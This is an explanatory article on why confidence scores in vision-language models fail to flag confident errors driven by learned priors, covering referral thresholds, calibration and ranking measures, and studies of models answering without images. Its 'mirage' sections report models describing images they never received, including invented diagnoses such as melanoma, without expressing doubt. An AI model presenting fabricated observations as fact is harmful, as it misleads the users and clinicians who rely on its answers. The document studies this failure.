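# Why confidence scores fail to flag confident prior-driven errors in multimodal models

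## How a confidence score decides which cases a person reviews

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes an image and text, usually a question, and answers in text. People use VLMs to describe photographs and read charts and documents, and researchers test them on medical questions, such as whether a chest radiograph shows fluid around the lung. Every VLM gets some answers wrong, but checking them all by hand would remove most of the reason for using one. The usual compromise is to give each answer a confidence score, a number that should reflect how likely the answer is to be right. Answers with a high score go through, and a person reviews the rest.

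A system that sends only low-scoring cases to a reviewer can miss prior-driven errors. The prior is the expectation a VLM learns in training about which answers usually go with which questions. When an image contradicts a strong prior, the model can still return the expected answer with a high score, so the case never reaches the reviewer. For example, it may list a fork beside the plate in a photograph without a fork, or read an abnormal scan as "normal" because most scans are normal.

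### From an image to a probability for each word

*LRCP* (2026), a paper on making VLMs cheaper to run, describes the common design. A vision encoder turns the image into a set of numerical vectors. A projector maps those vectors into the space in which the language model represents words, and the results are "visual tokens". (A token is otherwise a word or a piece of a word.) The language model then takes the visual tokens together with the tokens of the question and produces an answer one token at a time. If $v$ stands for the visual tokens, $t$ for the question and $y_1, \dots, y_L$ for the tokens of the answer $Y$, the probability of the whole answer is a product:

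$$p(Y \mid v, t) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid v, t, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Each factor comes from a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary, which *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) puts at hundreds of thousands of tokens. At every step, the language model computes a vector, and a final matrix converts it into these probabilities. The model then either takes the most probable token (greedy decoding) or draws one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

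Suppose a model is given a radiograph and asked, "Is there fluid around the lung? Answer yes or no." It might assign a probability of 0.91 to "no", 0.08 to "yes" and 0.01 to everything else. Greedy decoding would then return "no".

The formula does not measure how much the image contributes to the 0.91. If the radiograph is swapped for another, the distribution may change completely, or it may hardly change because "no" is the common answer to that question whatever the film shows. Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026) stress in *Grounded or Guessing?* that a language model can receive both image and text without both driving its answer.

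### Three scores for one answer

For a one-word answer, the 0.91 can be used directly as the confidence score. For multiple-choice questions, *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) restricts the model to a single label such as A, B, C or D and rescales the label probabilities to add up to one. In the radiograph example, the same rescaling gives 0.91 / 0.99, or about 0.92.

To score an answer of several tokens, a system must combine their probabilities, and the literature has not settled on a method. Take an answer of three tokens with probabilities 0.99, 0.50 and 0.99. *The Cost of Reasoning* includes the product among its measures, which gives 0.49 here and shrinks as answers get longer. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) uses the arithmetic mean, 0.83. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) uses the geometric mean, 0.79, because it does not depend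 on length. If the system accepts answers scoring 0.8 or more, this answer passes under the arithmetic mean and fails under the other two.

All of these numbers measure how probable a string of words was, which is related to whether the words are true but not the same. "Cardiomegaly" and "enlarged heart" mean the same thing and split the probability between them, so a model can give the finding a high probability overall and still give each wording a middling score. Calculating these numbers also requires token probabilities, which an interface that returns only text does not supply.

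A confidence score can come from asking the model for a number, which papers call stated or verbalized confidence. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues, 2026) tested this score on eight open-weight VLMs (models whose parameters anyone can download) reading brain MRI. Each model had to return an option and a confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers took the first integer after the word "Confidence" and divided it by 100. They consider the score attractive because it needs no second run or access to the model's internals, and because it is what a clinician would see on the screen.

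A model generates a stated confidence score such as 0.90 token by token, as it does its answer, without a separate internal measurement. Some models don't reliably produce a readable score. In a five-item pilot for *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, Qwen2-VL gave a readable number all five times, while SmolVLM did so only once with its best prompt. Most models in the brain MRI study gave hundreds of slices the same score, such as 0.90, so a threshold can only include all of those slices or none of them. *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) also reports that stated confidence in current VLMs often matches accuracy poorly.

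P(True) is a hybrid of the two approaches. The system asks the model whether its own answer is correct, then uses the probability of the affirmative token as the confidence score.

The last common score is agreement. The system puts the same question to the model $K$ times, sampling each time, and counts how often the most frequent answer appears. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, write it as

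$$SC = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

where $a_i$ is the answer in sample $i$, $\hat{a}$ is the majority answer and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Eight "no" answers out of ten give 0.8. This works with any model that returns text, but it costs $K$ runs in place of one, and with five samples the score can only move in steps of 0.2. For free-text answers somebody also has to decide which wordings count as the same answer, a problem that semantic entropy, a measure over groups of answers with the same meaning, tries to handle. And a model that returns the same wrong answer every time, a self-consistent error, gets a perfect 1.0.

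The three scores can disagree about one answer, and a fair comparison has to apply them all to that same answer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* warns against scoring the reference answer instead of the one the model gave. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026), which covers microscope images of bowel tissue, takes the written number and the probability of the label token from the same response, so any difference between them comes from the kind of score rather than from differences between responses.

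### The referral rule

Whichever score a system uses, it accepts an answer if the confidence $c$ is at least a chosen threshold $\tau$ and otherwise sends the case to a person. For automated health care, *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) recommends passing control to doctors when a diagnostic network's confidence is low.

C. K. Chow described the optimum rule for rejecting doubtful cases in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Suppose a wrong accepted answer has a loss of 1, a review has a loss of $d$, and the reviewer is always right. Accepting an answer with probability $p$ of being right has an expected loss of $1 - p$, so accepting is at least as good as review when $1 - p \le d$, that is, when $p \ge 1 - d$. If an error is ten times as bad as a review, $d$ is 0.1 and the threshold is 0.9. Chow's rule is optimal when the underlying probabilities are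 fully known. A VLM's confidence score is only a substitute for $p$, so the rule is not guaranteed to be optimal when it uses that score.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, gave the reject option its current name, selective classification, and the definitions that later work uses. Their selective classifier is a pair: a function that gives answers and a function that decides whether to accept each one. Two quantities describe its performance. Coverage is the share of cases that it accepts. Selective risk is the error rate among the accepted cases. For $n$ cases, the formulas that Sabbaghziarani and colleagues use come down to two counts: $A(\tau)$, the number of cases whose confidence is at least $\tau$, and $W(\tau)$, the number of wrong answers among them. Then

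$$\phi(\tau) = \frac{A(\tau)}{n}, \qquad R(\tau) = \frac{W(\tau)}{A(\tau)}$$

where $\phi$ is coverage and $R$ is selective risk.

Now an invented example. A VLM reads 1,000 radiographs and gets 900 right. The hospital sets the threshold at 0.9.

| | Read correctly | Read wrongly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score 0.9 or higher (accepted) | 760 | 40 | 800 |
| Score below 0.9 (referred) | 140 | 60 | 200 |
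| All radiographs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Coverage is 800 / 1,000, or 80%. Selective risk is 40 / 800, or 5%, half of the model's overall error rate of 10%. With this score, the reviewer sees 60 of the 100 errors. Had the hospital referred 200 films at random, the reviewer would have seen about 20, and the accepted films would still have had an error rate of about 10%.

The other 40 accepted films were misread. Nobody looks at them again, and nothing in the accepted pile distinguishes them from the 760 correct readings. The 5% error rate gives only their number, and a hospital would know that rate only if it had checked a sample of films with known diagnoses.

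Whether raising the threshold helps depends on the scores of the 40 errors. Suppose the hospital raises it to 0.95. If most of the errors scored between 0.90 and 0.95, they now go to the reviewer and selective risk drops. But if all 40 scored 0.95 or more, along with 460 of the correct readings, the rule accepts 500 films with 40 errors. Coverage falls to 50% and selective risk rises to 8%. The reviewer now reads 500 films instead of 200, and the extra 300 contain no errors.

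The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage for every possible threshold. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), by Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv, treats this curve as the full performance profile of a selective classifier. To choose a threshold, it sets a maximum risk and looks for the rule that meets it with the highest coverage. The curve is often summarized by the area under it, where lower is better. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, computes this area by ranking the cases from most to least trusted, taking the error rate among the first $k$ for each $k$, and averaging these rates.

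### Calibration and ranking

"Good confidence score" can mean two things, and a lot of confusion comes from mixing them up.

One meaning is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be right. The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts $n$ answers into bins by confidence and, for each bin $B_m$, takes the gap between the share of right answers and the average confidence. It then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

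$$ECE = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{n} \left| \mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m) \right|$$

Zero is perfect.

The other meaning is ranking, or whether the score puts right answers above wrong ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for a score unrelated to correctness and 1.0 for a perfect ranking. Del and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.738 for a single stated confidence on science and engineering questions, averaged over three open-weight text-only models. The wrong answer therefore had the higher score in roughly one pair out of four. Agreement between two samples did worse, at 0.666, and an equal mix of agreement and stated confidence from two samples did better, at 0.802.

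A score can do well on one of these and badly on the other. For example, ten answers, eight right and two wrong, could be given confidence scores in two ways.

| | Confidence on the 8 right answers | Confidence on the 2 wrong answers | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant score | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Low but ordered score | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.0 |

The constant score is perfectly calibrated, but it can't be used to choose which cases to refer, because every threshold accepts all ten answers or none. The ordered score makes no sense as a probability, but a threshold of 0.25 accepts exactly the eight right answers. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) makes the same argument with a model that always returns a value slightly above or below 0.5, and calls calibration and the ability to separate cases fully orthogonal.

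The radiographs show that a calibrated score can still miss errors. Suppose every accepted film has a confidence of 0.95 and every referred film 0.70. Of the accepted films, 95% are right, and of the 200 referred films, 140 are right, or 70%. Confidence matches accuracy in both groups, so ECE is zero, yet 40 of the accepted films are still wrong. A calibrated score of 0.95 means that about one in twenty answers with that score is wrong, but it doesn't show which one.

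AUROC comes closer to what a referral rule needs, but it averages over all pairs of right and wrong answers, while the rule accepts only the answers at the top of the ranking. Suppose again that there are ten answers, eight right and two wrong, ranked from highest to lowest score. If the errors rank fifth and sixth, a threshold can accept the first four answers without a mistake. If one error ranks first and the other last, any threshold that accepts an answer accepts an error. AUROC is 0.5 in both cases, but the area under the risk-coverage curve is about 0.15 in the first and 0.30 in the second.

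The same thing happens with real models. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) compares nine confidence scores on five open-weight VLMs answering medical image questions. It measures certified coverage, the share of answers a threshold can accept while labelled data guarantee, with 95% statistical confidence, that no more than 20% of the accepted answers are wrong. On SLAKE, a set of questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images, the score with the lowest calibration error (3.1%) certified 7.6% of answers, while two simple token-probability scores certified 11.5%. On GMAI-MMBench, a larger medical benchmark, two scores with nearly equal AUROC, 0.627 and 0.625, certified 2.1% and 7.1%. All of these figures pool the five models under one threshold, which lowers them. On SLAKE, for each of the three most accurate models taken alone, the best score certified around half of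 the answers.

Another test used the rule that a site without labelled data would use, accepting every answer that scored 0.8 or above. If the scores were calibrated, at most 20% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The error rate exceeded 20% in 12 of the 28 combinations of score, model and dataset in which any answers scored that high.

### What the rule assumes

The referral rule depends on errors having lower scores than right answers. It doesn't need this of every error, but it needs it of enough of them, and a little algebra shows how many. Let $e$ be the model's overall error rate, $S_w$ the share of wrong answers that clear the threshold and $S_r$ the share of right answers that clear it. Then

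$$R = \frac{e\,S_w}{e\,S_w + (1 - e)\,S_r}$$

For the radiographs, $e$ is 0.1, $S_w$ is 40/100 and $S_r$ is 760/900, so $R$ is 5%, as before. If wrong and right answers clear the threshold equally often, $R$ equals $e$ and referral is no better than picking films at random. If wrong answers clear it more often, the accepted cases have a higher error rate than the model's output as a whole.

The less accurate the model, the better its confidence score must separate right answers from wrong ones. To limit errors to 5% of the answers that clear the threshold, a model that is right 90% of the time needs its wrong answers to clear it a bit less than half as often as its right ones. For a model that is right 61% of the time, the average on SLAKE in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, wrong answers must clear it about one-twelfth as often.

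Sabbaghziarani and colleagues tested the assumption on 1,206 MRI slices from patients after treatment for glioma, a type of brain tumour. They tried every threshold for each of eight models, using the correct answers, which a hospital would not have in advance. At a 5% limit on errors, no threshold accepted any slices for any model. At a 10% limit, the best threshold accepted 24.4% of slices for Gemma-4-12B and no more than 2.5% for any other model. The reference labels came from tumour outlines rather than a radiologist reading each slice, so some of the counted errors may have been reasonable answers. The result still held for the four models that the researchers rechecked on a subset with only large lesions and clear negatives.

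Thresholding a confidence score is convenient, but even in theory it is not always the best way to decide which cases to refuse. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the case in which a perfect classifier exists and the system must never be wrong on a case it accepts. The best strategy there is to refuse every case on which the classifiers that fit the training data disagree, and they note that thresholding a score does not produce this rule. They also show that guaranteeing no errors on accepted cases can force the system to refuse everything.

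The assumption that wrong answers get low confidence scores is least reliable for prior-driven errors. When a model answers "no" because of a prior expectation, that expectation also gives "no" a high token probability. Repeated samples come from the same distribution, so agreement among them is high too.

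## How a strong prior produces a confident wrong answer

A VLM can give a wrong answer with high confidence because the image has too little evidence to overturn a reasonable expectation, or because the image has plenty of evidence but the model barely uses it. We can distinguish these cases with Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence.

The rule is easiest to apply in odds. A probability of 98% is the same as odds of 49 to 1. For a yes-or-no question about an image, let $O_0$ be the odds on "no" before anyone looks at the image. Let $L$ be the strength of the image's evidence for "yes", meaning how many times more often such an image turns up when the true answer is "yes" than when it is "no". The odds on "no" after looking are

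$$O = \frac{O_0}{L}$$

and the confidence in "no" is $O / (1 + O)$. A VLM does not store $O_0$ and $L$ as separate numbers. The formula helps in reasoning about its answers, but it does not describe the computation inside the model.

### Weak evidence and unused evidence

The numbers in this example are invented. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, which a radiograph can show as a thin line near the edge of the lung. At one hospital, 98% of chest films show no pneumothorax, so the prior odds on "no", $O_0$, are 49 to 1. A VLM reads a film with a faint line that appears five times as often on films with a pneumothorax as on films without one. The odds on "no" fall to 49 / 5 = 9.8 to 1, and the model answers "no" with 91% confidence. A referral rule with a threshold of 0.9 accepts this answer. If this patient does have a pneumothorax, the rule has let an error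 through even though the calculation is correct.

On another film the line is unmistakable and $L$ is 500. A reader who gives this evidence its full weight ends up with odds of 500 / 49, about 10 to 1, on "yes", which is a confidence of 91%. A model that underuses the image gets a different result. One simple way to represent underuse is to raise $L$ to a power $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

$$O = \frac{O_0}{L^{\lambda}}$$

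The image counts in full when $\lambda = 1$ and has no effect when $\lambda = 0$. When $\lambda = 0.2$, evidence of 500 to 1 shrinks to about 3.5 to 1. The odds on "no" are then 14 to 1, so the model answers "no" with 93% confidence.

| Film | Evidence for disease | Evidence after weighting | Answer | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faint line, full weight | 5 to 1 | 5 to 1 | No | 91% |
| Clear line, full weight | 500 to 1 | 500 to 1 | Yes | 91% |
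| Clear line, power of 0.2 | 500 to 1 | 3.5 to 1 | No | 93% |

Both wrong answers clear the threshold because the odds start at 49 to 1 in favor of "no", and a "no" passes as long as those odds stay above 9 to 1. At full weight, evidence of about 5.5 to 1 for "yes" is enough to send the film to a reviewer. When the evidence is raised to the power 0.2, it takes evidence of about 4,800 to 1 to send the same film to a reviewer, and about 280 million to 1 to make the model answer "yes".

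Even a perfectly calibrated model can make the faint-line error. Suppose 200 of 10,000 films have a pneumothorax, and the faint line appears on 100 of those 200 and on 980 of the other 9,800. Of the 1,080 films with the line, 980 (91%) are clear, which matches the model's confidence. On the films without the line, "no" is right 99% of the time. The referral rule accepts the model's answer on all 10,000 films and misses all 200 cases, yet the selective risk is only 2%.

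The model is badly calibrated on films with a clear line. When the evidence is 500 to 1, "no" is right about 9% of the time, but the model gives it 93%. An overall calibration check can miss this because there are too few such films to move the average. Suppose the clear line appears on 100 of the 200 films with a pneumothorax and on 10 of the 9,800 without one, which makes $L$ roughly 500. The model answers "no" at 93% on these 110 films and at about 98% on the remaining 9,890. All the scores fall between 0.9 and 1, so an ECE with ten equal-width bins puts them together. In that bin, the average confidence is 98.2% and the accuracy is 98.0%, a gap of 0.2 points.

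The two errors need different remedies, but the hospital cannot tell from the score which kind of film it has. Looking more closely at the faint-line film would not help much because the film is ambiguous, so the doctor needs a second view or a scan. Any competent reviewer who opened the clear-line film would see the line.

A calibrated model can also become miscalibrated when it is used in a new setting. In an emergency department where 10% of films show a pneumothorax, the true prior odds are 9 to 1 against one, and the faint line should lower the probability of "no" to 64%. A model that still uses prior odds of 49 to 1 reports 91%.

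The same arithmetic applies to an object that usually appears in a scene. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 97 of every 100 photographs of a laid dinner table include a fork. In one photograph, a napkin hides most of the space beside the plate, and the visible part favors "no fork" by 3 to 1. The right confidence in "there is a fork" is still about 92%. In another, the tablecloth beside the plate is plainly bare, which favors "no fork" by 400 to 1, and a careful viewer would answer "no fork" with 93% confidence. A model that raises that 400 to 1 ratio to the power 0.2 reports a fork with 91% confidence.

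### Why training can leave the image underused

Nothing in the formula explains why a model would end up with a low $\lambda$. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace it to the training objective. Training a VLM usually means minimizing cross-entropy, the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the reference answer. The best possible model that ignores the image has a higher loss than the best possible model that uses it. Ahmed and colleagues show that the difference is exactly

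$$I(A; V \mid Q) = H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V)$$

where $H(A \mid Q)$ is the uncertainty about the answer $A$ given only the question $Q$, and $H(A \mid Q, V)$ is what remains once the image $V$ is known too. The difference is the information that the image adds to the question.

When one answer is much more common than the others, looking at the image can reduce a model's training loss only slightly. If 2% of chest X-rays show a pneumothorax, the uncertainty before looking is 0.14 bits, so even a perfect reader saves at most 0.14 bits per question on average over a model that always predicts a 2% probability. If half of the X-rays showed one, the image could save a full bit. The training signal for using the image is therefore weakest for the rare findings that a hospital most wants to catch.

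Ahmed and colleagues also conjecture that, because the language part of a VLM has already been trained on huge amounts of text, it can exploit the text shortcut from the start, leaving the visual part little signal to improve. Their proof concerns the lowest loss that a model can reach, so it shows how small the penalty for ignoring images can be. Experiments are needed to measure how much a particular model ignores them.

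### Confidence on images that contradict the prior

*VAUQ* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether confidence scores still pick out errors when the image goes against expectation. It used ViLP, a dataset of 300 questions designed to expose reliance on language priors. Each question comes with one image whose answer a reader could guess from the text alone and two images whose answers contradict that guess. To invent a similar example, a question might describe zebras as striped and ask what pattern the animal in the picture has, once with an ordinary zebra and once with a spotted one. The test used 600 cases that pair the expected image with a contradicting one, and GPT-5 marked the models' answers right or wrong against the reference answers.

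The pilot experiment used LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open-weight model, and four scores:

- entropy, the spread of the probabilities over possible next tokens, averaged over the answer
- stated confidence from 0 to 100
- semantic entropy over several sampled answers
- EigenScore, which measures how much the model's internal vectors vary across sampled answers

All four scores got worse at detecting errors on the contradicting images, entropy by 40.9% and EigenScore by 26.0%. In a separate breakdown for the same model, the AUROC of entropy drops from 83.2% on the expected images to 48.4% on the contradicting ones. That is a fall of 35 points, or about 42% of the starting value, so the first two percentages appear to be relative falls. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, another open-weight model, the AUROC of entropy drops from 68.4% to 44.5%.

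Both figures are below chance, so a referral rule that used entropy on those images would do a little worse than sending cases to reviewers at random.

The odds formula suggests why this happens. When the image agrees with the prior, a wrong answer usually contradicts both and gets a low score. When the image contradicts the prior, the wrong answer is the expected one, so the prior raises its score and lowers the right answer's. Suppose the prior favors the expected answer 4 to 1 and the model has $\lambda = 0.2$. If the image evidence against the expected answer is overwhelming, at 10,000 to 1, the model gives the right answer with 61% confidence. If the evidence is only 10 to 1, a reader who used all of it would still reject the expected answer, but the model gives that answer with 72% confidence, higher than its confidence in the right answer on the first image. This is one reading of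 the results, since Park and colleagues did not estimate how much weight each model gave the image.

ViLP contains far more contradicting images than ordinary use does, which makes the weakness easy to measure but means the 48.4% does not predict a score's typical performance. On MMVet, a general benchmark, semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 81.3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, against 63.7% on the mixed ViLP set. A team that validated the score on MMVet would have had little warning of the weaker result on ViLP. The pilot led Park and colleagues to build VAUQ, a score that also measures how much the answer depends on the image.

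The wording of the prompt can also inflate confidence. Liu, Wang and He (2025), in *The Role of Model Confidence on Bias Effects in Measured Uncertainties*, gave GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL images with two true and two false descriptions and asked for a true one. They varied features that should not matter, such as phrasing, option order and image orientation, and used the average confidence over ten variants as the reference. A single prompt overstated confidence most on the questions where the reference confidence was low. This bias comes from the prompt rather than from expectations about the picture, but it also weakens a referral rule because it raises the scores of the cases that most need review.

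### Answers about images that were never sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) removed the image altogether. It defines a "mirage" as a response that describes visual details of an image the model never received, without expressing doubt or mentioning that the image is missing. Its benchmark, Phantom-0, has 200 open-ended questions, ten in each of 20 categories that include chest X-rays, skin lesions, licence plates, floor plans and paintings. Models received only the text of each question, with no system prompt and no hint that an image was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each response mentioned the missing image or showed any uncertainty, and the mirage rate is the share of responses that did neither.

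Models including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 described nonexistent images more than 60% of the time, averaged across categories. GPT-5 wrote a structured report on an absent chest X-ray and concluded that it showed no acute abnormality. Asked what tissue a missing microscope slide showed, GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle, each with suitable anatomical detail. Telling the models to base their statements on the visual evidence, a common instruction in evaluations, raised the rate to between 90% and 100% for most of them. The models noticed the missing image more often in the companies' own chat products, but adding a line to the prompt saying there was one attachment largely undid this.

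Asadi and colleagues recorded no token probabilities or stated confidence, so "confident" here describes the prose, and the 60% is not the share of answers that a referral rule would accept. Under the odds formula, $L$ is 1 when there is no image, so the confidence in "no pneumothorax" stays at the prior's 98%, higher than the 91% for the film with a faint line. A score of this kind would not show a reviewer that an upload had failed.

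The researchers also ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks with and without the images or video frames, and divided the accuracy without them by the accuracy with them. On average the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy. This ratio doesn't correct for lucky guesses, which matters when many questions have only a few options. A model that scores 80% on yes-or-no questions with images would keep 62.5% of that score by guessing at random.

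Guessing explains only part of the accuracy without images. On the image questions of MedXpertQA, a medical exam benchmark with five options per question, random choice would give 20%, but GPT-5.1 got 43.9% without images and 65.5% with them. Asadi and colleagues also claim that in every pairing of model and benchmark, the accuracy without images exceeded the accuracy that images added. Their own counts do not quite support this. Gemini 3 Pro answered 758 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA questions (37.9%) correctly without images and 77.8% with them, so images added 39.9 points, slightly more than it scored without them. The counts may come from a different run.

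To make the benchmark fairer, the researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, which left 514 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA questions. Luck alone would have removed about half, since three models guessing at random among five options have a 49% chance of producing at least one correct answer. Ahmed and colleagues applied the same rule to ten datasets with five models. It flagged 61% of multiple-choice questions, compared with the 70% expected from uniform guessing. It flagged 17.5% of open-ended questions, a more informative figure because lucky guesses are unlikely there.

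### A chest X-ray reader that has no images

ReXVQA is a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only language model, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public questions and answers, without the images. On held-out test questions, it outperformed all the frontier VLMs in the comparison and beat the average radiologist by more than 10%. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have learned the test answers beforehand.

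The text model had no image to read, so its accuracy came from patterns in the questions and answer options. Ahmed and colleagues gave 500 ReXVQA questions to five general-purpose VLMs with no special training on the benchmark. The models averaged 61% without images and 74% with them, compared with 25% for random choice. A question's wording can therefore create a strong prior even without any effect from disease prevalence. A model that fits such a prior well can be confident, accurate and calibrated on the benchmark, yet unable to detect a film that doesn't fit the prior.

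The radiologists did not train on 100,000 question-and-answer pairs from the same source as the test, so the comparison shows how predictable the test is but is weak evidence of who reads X-rays better. Asadi and colleagues also do not claim that VLMs never use images.

### What happens when the model is told to guess

Benchmark designers often test which questions need the image by removing it, telling a model so, and asking for a best guess. Asadi and colleagues compared this method with silent removal for GPT-5.1. The only difference was an instruction that said the image was gone and asked for a best guess and the reason for it. Accuracy was lower with the instruction on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, a set of university-level questions, it was lower in 23 subject categories, higher in five, and the same in two.

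The researchers think that a model proceeding as if the image were there draws on hidden regularities in the benchmark that it does not use when asked to guess. The experiment fits this explanation, which they call an inference, but it covers one model, and the added instruction also asked for a reason, which could change the answers by itself. The evidence is firmer that asking a model to guess can understate how well it does from the prior alone, so a question the model fails when guessing may still be answerable without the image.

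### Invented findings that lean towards disease

In the pneumothorax example, the prior favours "no" because most films are clear. Asadi and colleagues found a prior that favoured disease. They told Gemini 3 Pro that one image was attached, sent none, and asked it to describe the image and give a final diagnosis. They did this 200 times for each of five image types: chest X-ray, brain MRI, electrocardiogram, pathology slide and a photograph of a mole. "Normal" and responses with no diagnosis were among the most common single outcomes, but diagnoses of disease were more common in total, and included heart attacks that need immediate treatment, melanoma and carcinoma.

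Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model may answer a question about a missing image as if it had the most likely image for that question, because no training example shows it what to do without one. People collect and publish medical images mostly because they show something notable, so the most likely image would be abnormal. The team did not test this explanation on the diagnoses themselves.

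The prompt probably contributes too, since asking for a "final diagnosis" of "my skin mole" implies that there is a disease to name. When asked instead whether a chest X-ray had any abnormal findings, GPT-5 reported that the X-ray was clear, though this is a single response from another model. A prior can therefore produce errors other than a default-normal answer. The $O_0$ in the formula depends on the whole question, and a change in wording can change which answer it favors.

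### Newer models

*Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque et al., 2026) ran a related test on 14 VLMs, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3. It paired each question from ten datasets separately with the correct image, an unrelated image from the same field, an unrelated image from another field, and a black rectangle. A language model then checked whether each response expressed any uncertainty. The paper reports mirages as a share of all inputs, a quarter of which had the correct image, so the highest possible rate is 75%. The table converts these figures to a share of the inputs without a valid image.

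| Model | Ordinary prompt | Prompt that asks first whether the image fits |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76% | 15% |
| Kimi-K3 | 92% | 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 98% | 10% |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Nearly 100% | 79% |

The strongest models could usually detect that the image did not fit when the prompt asked them to check, but they rarely mentioned it otherwise. The first column overstates how often models invented content because responses were scored only on tone, so one that accurately described the wrong image counted as a mirage if it sounded sure.

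Ahmed and colleagues corrected for this with a judge that was also given a caption of the image actually shown. Across ten open-weight models, this judge classified 45% to 88% of responses to invalid images as mirages, compared with 70% to 98% for a judge given only the text. Both judges overcounted relative to human labels. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had the lowest rate of the ten, produced mirages on 74% of black images, 38% of wrong images from the same field and 24% of wrong images from another field. So the content of the image does affect the answer, most of all when it shows something very different from what the question describes. Within that model family, the overall rate fell as model size increased, from 45% at 7 billion parameters to 28% at 72 billion.

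Ahmed and colleagues tested five models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Llama 4 Scout, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.5) on 4,751 questions with and without their images. The effect of the images varied widely by dataset. Adding them raised the models' average accuracy from 41% to 43% on medical exam questions and from 12% to 89% on questions about scanned documents. The results for GPT-5.5, the newest closed model tested, are not very informative. It returned an empty response 79% of the time without images but also 38% of the time with them, so the empty responses cannot count as refusals. The output limit of 128 tokens may be responsible.

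*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) tests three open-weight models, Qwen3.5-27B, Gemma4-31B and GLM-4.6V-Flash, and the results split in the same way. On three of the tasks, removing the images barely changed the models' scores, and many of the scores without images came from constant answers that happened to match frequent labels. On tasks that depended on the image, removing it lowered accuracy by up to 60 points.

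The dependence is harder to see when a real image is present. *Mirage* does not test how often a model ignores an image it did receive. *Mirage Probes* (2026) treats such cases as impossible to identify from the answer alone, so it bases its labels on a comparison of the answers with and without the image. The closed models in all these tests date from June 2026 or earlier, so the rates may not hold for systems released since.

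## Why recalibrating or re-prompting leaves these errors in place

When a VLM gives 93% confidence to answers that are right 9% of the time, a team can recalibrate its scores or change the prompt. Recalibration takes the scores the model has already given and puts each one through a function fitted to labelled cases. A new prompt can ask the model to state its confidence in another way or to decline when it is unsure.

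Recalibration brings confidence scores much closer to accuracy, but the usual methods keep answers in the same order, so a confident wrong answer still ranks above the same right answers. This is true for any model or data. New prompts can change the order, but so far they have helped some models and hurt others.

### Three ways to adjust a score

Temperature scaling, which *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* introduced, works on logits, the raw numbers that a model turns into probabilities. It divides every logit by the same number $T$, the temperature. If $z_k$ is the logit of option $k$, the new probability is

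$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a higher one flattens them. The team picks the $T$ that makes the right answers in a labelled set most probable. For a yes-or-no question, applying $T$ raises the odds to the power $1/T$. When $T = 2$, odds of 10 to 1 become 3.2 to 1, so a confidence of 91% becomes 76%.

The temperature rescales odds that already combine the prior with the image. It shrinks both together, so it can't restore the weight that the model failed to give the image. For the film with an unmistakable line, underused evidence left the odds on "no" at 14 to 1. At $T = 2$ they fall to 3.8 to 1, and the model still answers "no", now with 79% confidence. Its confidence on the film with the faint line drops from 91% to 76%, so the model remains more confident on the film where the disease is easier to see.

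Platt scaling takes a finished score $c$, so it also works on a number that the model wrote out. It is logistic regression with one input:

$$s = \sigma(a c + d), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

The team chooses $a$ and $d$ so that the new scores $s$ best fit the right and wrong answers in the labelled set.

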